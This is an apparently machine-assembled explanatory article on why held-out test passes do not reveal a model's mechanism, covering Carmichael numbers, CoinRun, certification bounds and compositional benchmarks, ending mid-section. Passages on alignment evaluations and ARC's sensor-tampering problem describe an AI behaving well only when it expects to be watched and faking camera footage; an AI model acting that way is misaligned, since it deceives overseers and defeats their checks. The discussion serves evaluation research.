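# When passing a held-out generalization test does not show that a model uses the intended mechanism

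## What a held-out test is and why the mechanism behind a pass matters

A held-out test measures a machine learning model on examples that its developers kept out of training, to check whether it has learned something general or only memorized the examples it saw. A pass is evidence that the model gives right answers on new examples of the same kind, but it does not show how the model reaches them. Two models with equal scores can use different procedures, which may give different answers on inputs that nobody tried. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on neural network internals, describes testing on held-out inputs as the default way of assessing deep learning systems and argues that it cannot identify the mechanism behind a score.

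### In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a set of examples, the training data. Developers commonly collect one large set of examples and split it at random, using most of it for training and the rest for the test. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, meaning the same source with the same mix of cases. Such a test is called in-distribution, or "i.i.d." ("independent and identically distributed") in much of the literature.

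D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a good in-distribution score as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Because this guarantee covers only aggregate performance, a model can fail on every instance of a rare kind of input and lose almost nothing in its score. The guarantee also doesn't extend to data from any other distribution.

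An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) shows how current alignment work builds such tests. For power-seeking, the researchers tested on games held back from the same benchmark. For hallucination, they used a different dataset. For prompt injection, where text that a model reads contains planted instructions, they changed the task format and made the model act as an agent. They kept the cause of each failure the same, reasoning that one failure can have several causes and a fix for one may not work for another. Passing these tests is therefore evidence that a fix works in new scenarios with the same known cause, but it does not show whether the fix works when the same failure has a different cause.

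### Mechanisms, shortcuts and underdetermination

A mechanism is the procedure inside a model that produces its outputs, described at a stated level of detail. Barez and colleagues describe it as the organization of the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output), and of the operations on them, that yields a given behavior. Any claim about a mechanism has to include the level of detail, because two programs that multiply correctly by different steps have the same mechanism if it is described only as "multiplies", but not if the description includes the individual steps.

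The intended mechanism is the one the developers wanted the model to learn. In alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend, the intended mechanism is often a motive, such as wanting to be honest. A rival mechanism is any other procedure or motive that would also explain the observed behavior. A shortcut is a rival mechanism that works on the data at hand but fails on other inputs the task covers.

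Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. A model could therefore sort the pictures in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. An in-distribution test has the same regularities as the training data, so a model using any of these rules would pass. The network had learned to use position, and when the researchers changed where the objects appeared, its accuracy fell to chance. An out-of-distribution test that varied only the objects' size would have missed this, because it would catch a model that counts pixels but not one that uses position.

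Underdetermination means that the evidence fits several mechanisms. The in-distribution score for stars and moons, for example, fits three rules. Underspecification is narrower and means that one training procedure can return many models with equal held-out scores but different behavior elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues found this in models that differed only in incidental choices such as the random seed. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) describe a photo collection in which birds appear in nature and cars in cities. A model can label the photos by the object or by the background, and only a picture such as a bird in a street shows which it uses. They conclude that, without further assumptions, a developer cannot use in-distribution accuracy to pick the model that will do best out of distribution.

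Underdetermination can remain even when training is perfectly repeatable. A training procedure might produce a model that uses the position rule on every run, and someone who looked only at in-distribution scores could not tell.

### A worked example with prime numbers

The size of the problem is easiest to see when both rules are exact. Suppose a model must decide whether a whole number n from 2 to 10,000 is prime. The intended rule is "n is prime". Fermat proved that if n is prime and a is coprime to n (the two share no factor greater than 1), dividing a^(n−1) by n leaves remainder 1. The Fermat test with base a checks for this remainder. The number 7 passes with base 2 because 2^6 = 64 = 9 × 7 + 1, and 15 fails because dividing 2^14 by 15 leaves remainder 4. The rival rule is "n passes the Fermat test for every base a coprime to n".

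Every prime passes the Fermat test, and so do some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. A number n passes for every coprime base exactly when it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime p that divides n. A prime meets this condition trivially, since its only prime factor is itself. 561 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. The example comes from *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. ARC is interested in the example because the same test result has two unrelated explanations.

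Seven Carmichael numbers lie below 10,000: 561, 1105, 1729, 2465, 2821, 6601 and 8911. On the other 9,992 numbers in the range the two rules agree. Now let the developers hold out a random 10% of the range, about 1,000 numbers, and test a model that in fact uses the Fermat rule. Each Carmichael number has a 90% chance of staying out of the sample, so the sample misses all seven with probability of about

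0.9^7 ≈ 0.48.

The wrong rule therefore gets a perfect score nearly half the time. If the developers allow one error in the thousand, it passes about 85% of the time.

A perfect score is certain under the prime rule and has probability 0.48 under the Fermat rule, so it roughly doubles the odds in favor of the prime rule. Someone who started at even odds should end at about 68% for the prime rule. A tester can judge the score more accurately by checking the sample for Carmichael numbers. If it contains 561, a perfect score eliminates the Fermat rule, because 561 is a separating item, an input on which the intended mechanism and a named rival give different answers. A perfect score on a sample with no Carmichael numbers doesn't help decide between the two rules, however large the sample is.

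A wider range makes a random test less likely to include a Carmichael number. There are 20,138,200 of them below 10^21, roughly one in 50 trillion, so a random test of a million numbers from that range has about one chance in 50 million of including any. Carmichael numbers are rare in the sampled range, but they belong to it, so these failures are in-distribution.

An error this rare hardly matters to a user whose inputs arrive at random, but it does matter once someone searches for inputs that the rule accepts. ARC describes using AI to look for a large prime with some additional property, with the Fermat test as the working definition of "prime". If the property is rare among primes and common among composites, the search may well return a Carmichael number. For example, the only multiples of 7 between 8 and 10,000 that the Fermat rule accepts are 1729, 2821, 6601 and 8911, and none of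 them is prime.

### Rivals that are wrong and rivals that are only different

Two different procedures can both give the right answer for every input, unlike the Fermat rule, which fails for some numbers. For example, we can test whether a number n above 1 is prime by trying every possible divisor up to its square root, or by checking whether n divides (n − 1)! + 1, which is true for every prime and no other n. These computations are very different but always give the same answer, so no test of outputs can distinguish them. Someone who only wants correct answers doesn't need to. The difference matters to someone who makes a claim about the procedure itself, or who plans to modify the model and needs to know what the change will affect.

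Whether a rival mechanism is always right depends on the range of inputs considered. A stored list of the 1,229 primes below 10,000 correctly classifies every number up to 10,000 but is useless beyond that. The Fermat rule makes no mistakes below 561. So a judgment that a rival is harmless must specify which inputs the model will receive, and it no longer applies once the model is used on a wider range.

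### A rival goal: the coin-collecting agent

In the best-known AI safety demonstration of a rival mechanism, the mechanism is a goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. A generator produces a practically unlimited supply of new levels, so memorizing a route does not help. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

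The agent did well on levels of that kind. New levels from the same generator are an in-distribution held-out test, which an agent can pass either by going to the coin or by going right. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent's abilities carry over to the new setting but it pursues the wrong goal there. The result was consistent across random seeds, so retraining the agent and comparing the copies would not have exposed the problem.

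An agent heading right will often run into the coin on the way, so collecting it doesn't show that the agent was seeking it. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference could come entirely from greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Moving the coin showed that the agent was not pursuing the intended goal, but it left more than one alternative. The agent might have been heading right, or it might have been heading for the wall next to the coin's original location. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as going to the coin's original location, which fits the first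 test but not the one with the permeable wall.

Fixing the problem took only a small change to the training levels, given knowledge of which regularity to break. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the outcome. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Predicting the learned goal in advance is harder and is still a research question. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to forecast the goal from the training pipeline, using agents from more than 100 pipelines, each tested in more than 250 out-of-distribution environments.

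### Why alignment evaluations depend on the mechanism

Langosco and colleagues could move the coin and see how the agent behaved. Alignment evaluators often can't run a comparable test. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the basic difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes." An AI system must reject catastrophically dangerous options, but nobody can safely test whether it will by offering it real ones. Evaluators instead offer harmless imitations and infer from the system's response how it would act if the danger were real.

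Whether a pass predicts behavior outside the test depends on the mechanism that produced it. Suppose a model declines to sabotage its developers' work in every staged scenario. It may decline because it has the motive they wanted, or because it expects that they are watching. Both motives produce the same test results, but they could produce opposite behavior in a real case where the model believed that nobody would notice. If both led to the same choice in every situation the model could meet, the difference would matter no more to the developers than the difference between two correct ways of testing for primes. But developers can seldom know whether that is the case.

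*The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism* argues that alignment evaluations are reassuring only to the extent that the model cannot reliably distinguish them from deployment. A model that is usually fooled therefore still reveals something about what it would do. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a model weak enough to believe in fake weapons or escape routes is a different system from one that has real ones in front of it and understands them in detail. This objection is weaker against conclusions about the tested model than against conclusions about its more capable successors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the same worry about alignment techniques. Researchers can test these reliably only on models weaker than humans, and the techniques may not work on stronger ones, where both the model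 and the inputs have changed.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for any inference from a safety test to deployment. First, the sample must be large enough to detect the differences that matter. A thousand random integers were too few to catch an error that occurs about once in 1,400. Second, the test inputs must represent those of deployment. The standard coin levels did not represent levels with the coin elsewhere. Third, passing must be evidence of an underlying safety property and not of "having learned to pass". Adding more test items of the same kind can meet the first requirement, but it does not help with the third if the intended mechanism and its rival produce the same behavior on every item.

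## What a finite set of tests can certify

An evaluator has to choose the claim a test should support before choosing the test items. Suppose a model adds two whole numbers, each below 2^20 (about a million). The evaluator might claim that the model gets at least 99.9% of pairs drawn from a stated source right, that it gets every pair right, or that it uses a particular procedure, such as adding digit by digit and carrying. Three thousand correct answers on random pairs from that source are enough to support the first claim but far too few for the second. They are evidence for the third only if other procedures would have given wrong answers on some of those pairs.

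### Average performance on a stated distribution

If a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs in some distribution, the chance that it passes N independent random tests from that distribution is (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.001 and N = 3,000, this is just under 5%. An evaluator who sees 3,000 passes and no failures can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a model with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such sets of 3,000 tests. The 95% bound is roughly 3/N, so it takes about three million tests without a failure to put the failure rate below one in a million.

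Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) point out in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that this kind of guarantee depends only on the random sampling. The evaluator doesn't need to know anything about the model, as long as the model doesn't change during the test. For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't show what procedure the model uses. The Fermat rule makes seven errors up to 10,000, so it would qualify for a certificate of an error rate "below 0.1%" on that range.

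Developers often care about a model's performance on several distributions, such as patients at different hospitals. Wu and colleagues call these environments and ask how many tests it takes to estimate a model's average error in each of m environments to within ε. If the environments share no inputs, results from one may not help estimate the error in the others, and the number of tests needed grows in proportion to m/ε².

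If the environments overlap, the evaluator can draw all the tests from one pooled distribution q and use each result many times. An input that is twice as common in one hospital as in the pool counts double in the estimate for that hospital, and an input that never occurs there counts zero. This reweighting adds noise, and the amount depends on how far an environment p departs from the pool, measured by

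χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(z) · (p(z)/q(z) − 1)²,

where the sum runs over all inputs z. Let V be this value for the worst-fitting environment when the evaluator has chosen the best possible pool. Wu and colleagues prove that a number of tests of order (1 + V) · log(m/δ)/ε² is enough, where δ is the accepted risk that any of the estimates is off by more than ε.

For example, suppose each of 1,000 environments draws evenly from a different half of one large collection of inputs, and the pool is the whole collection. Every ratio p/q is then 2 or 0, so V is at most 1. Sharing tests across environments requires about 500 times fewer tests than testing each environment separately, up to constant factors. The number of tests needed can still depend on the number of environments, m, because Wu and colleagues also construct families with V at most 1 that need at least on the order of log(m)/ε² tests.

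The guarantee requires the evaluator to know the environments in advance. It extends to a new environment only if that environment is close to a known one. For example, if no set of inputs differs in probability by more than 0.01 between the two, the model's average error differs by at most 0.01.

### Correctness on every input

A single error refutes the claim that a model adds every pair of numbers correctly, but errors may be far too rare for sampling to detect. Wu and colleagues prove that testing can't settle such claims even approximately, and that knowing the model is a small circuit doesn't help.

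In their setting, the inputs are strings of n bits, so there are 2^n of them. Let C be the number of inputs on which the model fails. An evaluator makes T queries, may choose each one in the light of earlier answers, may use randomness, and must then estimate C to within M. Wu and colleagues show that if

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2),

no strategy can give a good enough estimate with probability 2/3 for every small circuit.

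In the proof, a fair coin toss decides which of two models the evaluator gets. Heads gives a model with no failures, and tails gives a model that fails on a randomly placed block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs and is right everywhere else.

Suppose the evaluator uses no randomness. As long as every answer is correct, each next query is predetermined, so the T queries the evaluator would ask the perfect model are fixed before the coin is tossed. A randomly placed block contains any given query with probability about (2M + 1)/2^n, so it contains at least one of the T queries with probability at most about T(2M + 1)/2^n, which the condition limits to 1/4. With probability at least 3/4, the faulty model therefore answers every query correctly, and the evaluator sees the same answers the perfect model would give.

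After a clean run, the evaluator has to give the same estimate for both models. If the estimate is M or less, it is off by more than M for the faulty model, which has 2M + 1 failures. The evaluator then fails whenever the coin lands tails and the queries miss the block, which happens with probability at least 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. If the estimate is above M, it is off by more than M for the perfect model, so the evaluator fails whenever the coin lands heads, which happens with probability 1/2. Both probabilities exceed the allowed 1/3. Randomizing the strategy doesn't help, because a randomized strategy is a random choice among fixed strategies that all fail at least 3/8 of the time.

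A circuit that fails only on a consecutive block of inputs can be small. To fail exactly on the inputs from a to b, it only has to check that x is at least a and at most b, and comparing an n-bit number with a fixed number takes a number of gates proportional to n. An evaluator who knows the model is small therefore can't rule out such a block, although they could rule out arbitrarily scattered failures if those required an enormous circuit, as they might.

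For the adding model, two 20-bit numbers make an input of n = 40 bits, so there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. With M = 1,000, the faulty model fails on 2,001 of them, and the condition holds for any T up to 2^38/2,001, or about 137 million. So 137 million queries do not reliably distinguish a model with no failures from one with 2,001. The faulty model might add everything correctly except when the first number is 531,204 and the second is from 10,000 through 12,000.

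This doesn't contradict the sampling guarantee. After 137 million random tests with no failures, an evaluator can infer that the failure rate is below about two in a hundred million. The faulty model's rate is about two in a billion, which is within that bound.

The theorem is a worst-case result that proves such circuits exist, not that training tends to produce them. It covers only Boolean circuits. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks and transformers but have not proved them. An isolated block of failures in a trained adder might be very unlikely, but showing this would require knowledge of how training works. It is harder to assume such failures are unlikely if someone may have planted them, or if the model's behavior depends on signs that it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a similar limit for the latter case.

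### Assumptions that do the certifying

Wu and colleagues also give an exception in which a few tests are enough. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Suppose an evaluator knows that a model computes some parity function and wants to check that it is the right one. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Flipping a bit that only one of them uses changes that function's output but not the other's, so the inputs fall into pairs with one agreement and one disagreement each. A wrong function therefore passes 20 random tests with probability 2^−20, less than one in a million.

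The difference from the hidden block comes from how often a wrong candidate fails. A wrong parity function is wrong on half of all inputs, whereas a model with a hidden block is wrong on about two in a billion. The number of candidates does not explain the difference, because on 40-bit inputs there are about 1.1 trillion parity functions and almost exactly as many places to put a block of 2,001 failures.

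The 20 tests alone do not show that the model computes a parity function, because a model that computed the right parity except on a small block of inputs would almost certainly pass them too. The strength of the certificate depends on the evaluator's reasons for excluding such a model, which might come from the architecture, the training process or the network's internals. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators state their assumptions along with any guarantee.

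Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, provide a case in which such an assumption can be checked. They showed videos of a droplet falling past a ruler to vision-language models, which process images and text, and asked for the droplet's speed. The correct calculation multiplies the movement in pixels per frame (d) by the millimeters per pixel (c) and the frames per second (r). To find out which of these inputs a model uses, the researchers changed them and watched the answer. They assumed that the answer has the form

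κ · d^a · c^b · r^e,

where κ is a constant and an exponent of zero means that the model ignores that input.

Taking logarithms turns each kind of change, whatever its size, into one linear equation in the exponents, so three unknown exponents need three independent changes. For example, enlarging the picture and the ruler together doesn't change the right answer, so it can't distinguish a model that measures the speed from one that gives the same number for every video. Relabeling the ruler does distinguish those two, but it can't distinguish the model that gives a constant answer from one that tracks the droplet and ignores the ruler.

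If a model belongs to the assumed class, three suitable changes are enough to determine which inputs it uses. But for one model, two relabelings of the ruler implied values of b with opposite signs, so no formula of the assumed form could fit. Additional tests can refute the assumption that a model belongs to the class, but passing them does not prove it.

### Telling mechanisms apart when the outputs agree

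When two mechanisms give the same output, an evaluator has to examine the computation to tell which one produced it. Suppose two clearly distinct mechanisms can each lead a program to output 1. ARC asks whether there is always an efficient way to tell which of them produced the 1 on a particular input.

ARC's interest comes from a problem it calls sensor tampering. An AI system might predict what cameras will show after each possible action and pick an action with good predicted footage. The footage might look good because people will be safe and happy, or because the action would feed the cameras a convincing fake. If the predictor uses distinct mechanisms for these two cases, and distinct mechanisms can always be told apart, developers could reject actions that fake the footage without having seen an example of one.

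ARC knew of no clear counterexample. Its hardest case is the Fermat test. Better tests can tell primes from Carmichael numbers, but mathematicians lacked them until the 1970s, and ARC sees no obvious way to derive them automatically from the Fermat test. A training process might likewise find a mechanism without finding a way to tell it from another. The essay's author put the chance at about 20% that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. One reason for doubt is that "distinct mechanisms" has no precise definition, so failing to find counterexamples is weak evidence.

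If the claim is false, inspecting the network wouldn't solve the problem either, because no inspection method can efficiently make a distinction that no efficient algorithm can make. Training a model to report tampering honestly would fail for the same reason. ARC's fallback proposals rely on other facts about tampering. One proposal is to install so many redundant sensors that faking all of them is harder than doing the task properly. ARC is uneasy about this because safety would then depend on the defenders keeping their advantage.

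A researcher at ARC, writing in a personal capacity in 2026, reports that nobody has yet stated a well-defined conjecture about detecting when good results have the wrong cause, and that this work is mostly low priority. ARC has concentrated on the more concrete goal of using a network's structure, instead of samples, to estimate how often it behaves in a given way.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the potential gain with an alarm that goes off only when three conditions hold at once. If the conditions are independent and each has a one-in-a-million probability, the alarm goes off with probability 10^−18. Measuring that directly would take about 10^18 random runs, whereas measuring the conditions separately takes about three million. The reduction comes from knowing that the conditions are independent, which is again a premise about the system's structure.

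ARC is strict about what counts as structural knowledge connecting tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose an estimator has a rough structural argument that a network's average output is 0, and then gets the output 1 on each of 100 inputs. ARC wants it to estimate the average over all 2^n inputs as 100/2^n, rather than the 1 that sampling would give, because its structural argument doesn't connect those 100 inputs to the rest.

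### Whether the mechanism matters if the behavior is right

A natural objection is that users need correct outputs, and that a mechanism matters only so far as it affects those outputs. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) calls two systems "weakly equivalent" if they compute the same input-output function, whatever their internal processes. Users lose nothing by ignoring the difference between such systems, as with the two correct ways of testing for primes. *Position* (2026), which favors behavioral tests, adds that research on internals can support strong claims about causes within a system, but that its findings are difficult to turn into descriptions of behavior that hold across settings.

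The objection is sound when the claim concerns average performance and the model will be used on the distribution the evaluator sampled. It is less convincing elsewhere, because weak equivalence is a claim about every input. A finite test establishes agreement only on the tested inputs, so the evaluator needs some reason to expect agreement on the others. As ARC's executive director argues in *Returning to ARC*, developers who don't understand why a network works can't tell which changes to its inputs would make it stop working.

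Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that a model generalizes reliably outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. The parts and operations of the representation must correspond to those of the process, so that the two agree by construction on every admissible input. A representation that only fits the training data closely does not meet this criterion.

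Some of the evidence comes from ReLU networks, a common type whose output is made of straight-line pieces. When such a network learns x² from examples between −3 and 3, it continues beyond 3 in a straight line, roughly 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it predicts about 27 instead of 36. When it learns |x|, which consists of two straight lines, it extrapolates with almost no error. Accurate extrapolation also requires training data that show the whole pattern. A ReLU network can represent a zigzag with fifty teeth, but after training on three of them it does not continue with the other forty-seven.

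In another experiment, Rocha and colleagues trained networks on sin(x² + y²) at points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin and tested them between 2.2 and 4. A network built from sine functions fitted the training data one to two orders of magnitude better than a ReLU network, but its error at the new distances was still above 1, even though the function's values stay between −1 and 1. A search through possible formulas found the exact expression, which does extrapolate. This success again depended on an assumption about the class of candidates. The search had the sine function among its building blocks, and when the researchers removed it, the search returned a wrong formula.

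Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is not a theorem and describe results that would refute it, such as a fitted network that exactly matches a curved law on test inputs chosen by an adversary. Even if the criterion holds, it only partly answers the objection, because many users don't need exact agreement and would accept a small error over a limited range.

The criterion also leaves unclear how detailed the match between the two structures must be. If structural equivalence requires the same steps, at least one of the two correct prime tests lacks it but still extrapolates perfectly. If it requires only the same relation between inputs and answers, the criterion amounts to little more than the claim that a model is right everywhere when it computes the right function, which someone who cares only about behavior can accept.

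Two proved results support a more modest connection between behavior and what is inside a model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) shows that an agent which performs well enough under a large set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals and that succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. By offering such an agent choices between two incompatible goals and observing which it pursues, they can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

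√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent still reveals P to within 0.1. An agent that is competent only at single-step goals may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

A broadly competent model must therefore have certain information, but its competence doesn't show how it stores and uses that information. Two agents with quite different procedures could yield the same estimates of P. The conclusion that a model has this information also assumes that it is competent across the required goals, which an evaluator who has only test results must first establish from a finite sample.

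## Compositional tests passed by shortcuts

Compositional generalization is the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who knows "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" understands "jump twice" the first time they hear it. A score on ordinary held-out data shows little about a model's procedure, so researchers who study compositional generalization build tests that only a model with the right procedure should pass. They keep chosen combinations, lengths or depths out of the training data and then test the model on exactly those. A model that has only memorized combinations should fail, so researchers took a pass as evidence that the model had learned a rule. That inference holds only if no other procedure can handle the missing cases, and in several experiments another procedure did.

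### SCAN and COGS

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network must translate into actions. "Jump left", for example, becomes a left turn followed by a jump. They held out commands for testing in three ways. The best network got 99.8% right when a random fifth of the commands was held out. The best network got 20.8% right when training used commands needing up to 22 actions and testing used those needing 24 to 48. In the third test, the networks were trained on "jump" only by itself and on the other verbs in every combination, and the best network got 1.2% right on commands such as "jump twice".

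A network with the rule "to translate 'x twice', translate x and repeat the result" would need only the meaning of "jump" to pass. Lake and Baroni concluded that their networks could not extract such rules. When they repeated the third test with "turn left" in place of "jump", accuracy reached 90%, but this near-pass is hard to attribute to a rule. The training data contained many left turns in the outputs for commands such as "walk left", so the networks had already seen how that action fits into longer sequences. In one typical run, all 45 errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. The network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on the simpler "jump right and turn left".

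*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply to Lake and Baroni, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. Convolutional networks later did better on SCAN than Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that the convolutional networks' errors were also unsystematic, which suggests that these networks had not fully mastered any of the rules.

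*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses a test closer to natural language. A model translates English sentences into a logical notation that records, for instance, who did what to whom. The test covers 21 kinds of gap in the training data, with 1,000 sentences for each. Some gaps are lexical. For example, "hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject and in the test as an object. Others are structural. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear in training only as objects and in the test as subjects, and clauses nest up to two deep in training but three to twelve deep in the test. Networks scored 96–99% on in-distribution sentences and 16–35% on the gaps. In a clear case of underspecification, scores from runs that differed only in the random seed had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points on the gaps and close to zero in-distribution.

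Newer systems can also have similar in-distribution accuracy but differ in how well they combine rules. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026) compared two ways of generating training data about new rules, one with a worked solution in view and one with only the rule sheet. The resulting models had similar accuracy on held-out practice items, but those trained on data generated from only the rule sheet were better at applying several new rules in sequence.

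Kim and Linzen acknowledged that a model could fill the gaps in many ways, but they expected a successful model to follow the compositional principles that guide human speakers. That expectation is weak for the lexical gaps, because filling them amounts to putting words into fixed templates, as *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out. The structural gaps seemed to be a better test, since filling them appeared to require building a sentence's meaning through a tree of phrases.

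Bruns (2025), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, showed that a program with no recursive rules can pass nearly all of these tests. He wrote it by hand, in a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, for a variant of COGS with the same sentences and a simpler notation. The program matches each sentence against 19 flat patterns. It handles phrases like "on the plate" by mostly ignoring any noun that follows a preposition when it looks for the subject or object. It scored 100% on 20 of the 21 generalization tests, including both kinds of deep nesting, and 92% on the one in which a noun modified by such a phrase becomes the subject.

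Bruns wrote the program himself, so it shows that a transformer could work this way, but not that training would produce one that does. Its existence still means that a high score alone does not establish that a model uses a tree-structured rule. Whether the program counts as a shortcut depends on the task. Its patterns cover the sentence types in the COGS grammar, so it is nearly always right within that grammar, but a language with more sentence types would need more patterns.

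Low scores can also be misread. COGS tests whether a model produces a meaning in one particular notation, and *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of that notation strongly affected scores.

### Chains of 80 relations

The clearest recent example of an illusory pass comes from a test of depth. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow chains of facts. For example, the performer of "Imagine" is John Lennon, and his spouse is Yoko Ono, so following "performer" and then "spouse" from "Imagine" leads to Yoko Ono. The experiments used arbitrary symbols for the entities and relations. Given a starting entity and a list of relations, a model had to name the final entity without writing down the ones in between. The models were transformers that run the same few layers repeatedly, so a user can allow more passes for a longer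 chain.

Models trained on chains of up to 40 relations did well on chains of 80, but Kohli and colleagues found that the model was getting the answer from the last few relations instead of following the chain. The models had appeared to look up the next entity repeatedly, but their success also implied that they resolved several steps within a single layer. To investigate, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces internal activations from one run with those from another to see which of them cause the output. They took two chains of 60 relations, swapped in activations from the second chain at one position and one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer changed. The large changes were concentrated near the end of the list.

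A patching result on one chain would be weak evidence about the others, but the way the facts were connected explains why the same thing should happen generally. Suppose a relation r sends four entities, A, B, C and D, to B, and a second relation s sends B to D. Then every chain whose last two relations are r and then s leads to D, regardless of where it starts or whether it has two relations or 80.

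No single relation has to be this extreme. Suppose instead that t and u each merge entities in pairs:

| Relation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | C | C | A | A |
| u | B | D | B | D |

After t, only A and C are possible, and u maps both to B. So every chain that ends with t and then u has the answer B, although each relation alone still leaves two possible answers. Gaps in the facts have a similar effect. If B is the only entity that has a relation v, any valid chain that uses v must be at B just before v.

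On data like this, the final relations determine the answer, so a model that ignores everything before them makes almost no mistakes. Longer chains don't make the test harder, because the extra relations come at the front and don't affect the answer. Kohli and colleagues would not have exposed the problem even by testing chains of 800 relations.

They fixed this by making every relation a permutation of the entities, so each relation links every entity to exactly one destination, and no two entities share a destination. Different starting entities therefore still lead to different answers after several relations. The new dataset had 200 entities and 10 relations. Whatever the last few relations are, the 200 entities that could precede them lead to 200 different answers. Since the starting entities are drawn evenly, a model that used every relation but ignored the starting entity would be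 right about once in 200 attempts. A model that ignored just one relation would usually have ten candidate answers left and could do little better than one in ten.

The apparent depth shrank considerably. Kohli and colleagues now trained in stages, adding longer chains only after a model reached 95% on held-out chains of the current length. They had chains of up to 40 relations available, but a model that made eight passes through its layers stalled after 16 relations. With more passes at test time, it reached 24. When they trained models only on chains of up to 12 relations, the eight-pass model reached 19 and a six-pass model reached 14. The best of these models therefore handled chains about one and a half times as long as those they trained on. The earlier models had trained on much longer chains and had seemed to handle chains at least twice as long as those.

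The remaining effect is still generalization to greater depth, which ordinary transformers without repeated layers did not show, even with 24 layers. It required extra passes at test time, and too many passes made the predictions worse. It also depended on weight initialization. With the usual random initialization, extra passes ranged from no benefit to a clear benefit across five seeds of one five-pass model.

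Because of the permutations, a model with high accuracy must use the start and all the relations, but it may not follow the chain one step at a time. It could combine neighboring relations first and then apply the results to the starting entity, just as (2 × 3) × 4 and 2 × (3 × 4) give the same product. That procedure also gives the right answer on every chain, so the repaired test cannot distinguish it from step-by-step lookup.

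*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes an experiment with planted shortcuts. During training, a signal unrelated to the intended computation always agreed with the answer. In one version, the signal was whether the final answer appeared at an even or odd position in the model's written reasoning. When the test broke this link, models that reasoned in one continuous text often gave the answer that matched the signal. A recursive model, which never had the signal in its working context, was much more stable. Hiding the signal protected the recursive model in the same way that the permutations protected the repaired chains, by removing the information the shortcut relied on.

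### Perfect scores on shifted grids

In the chain experiment, the researchers could show that their test items were at fault. It is harder to judge a model that gets every test item right by a method its designers built in. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) studied such a case in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, using 32-by-32-pixel images that each contained one red or blue object on a black canvas. The model received an image and an instruction and had to produce the transformed image. The instruction was to move the object six pixels left or up in the Translate world, and to turn it by 90 or 180 degrees in the Rotate world.

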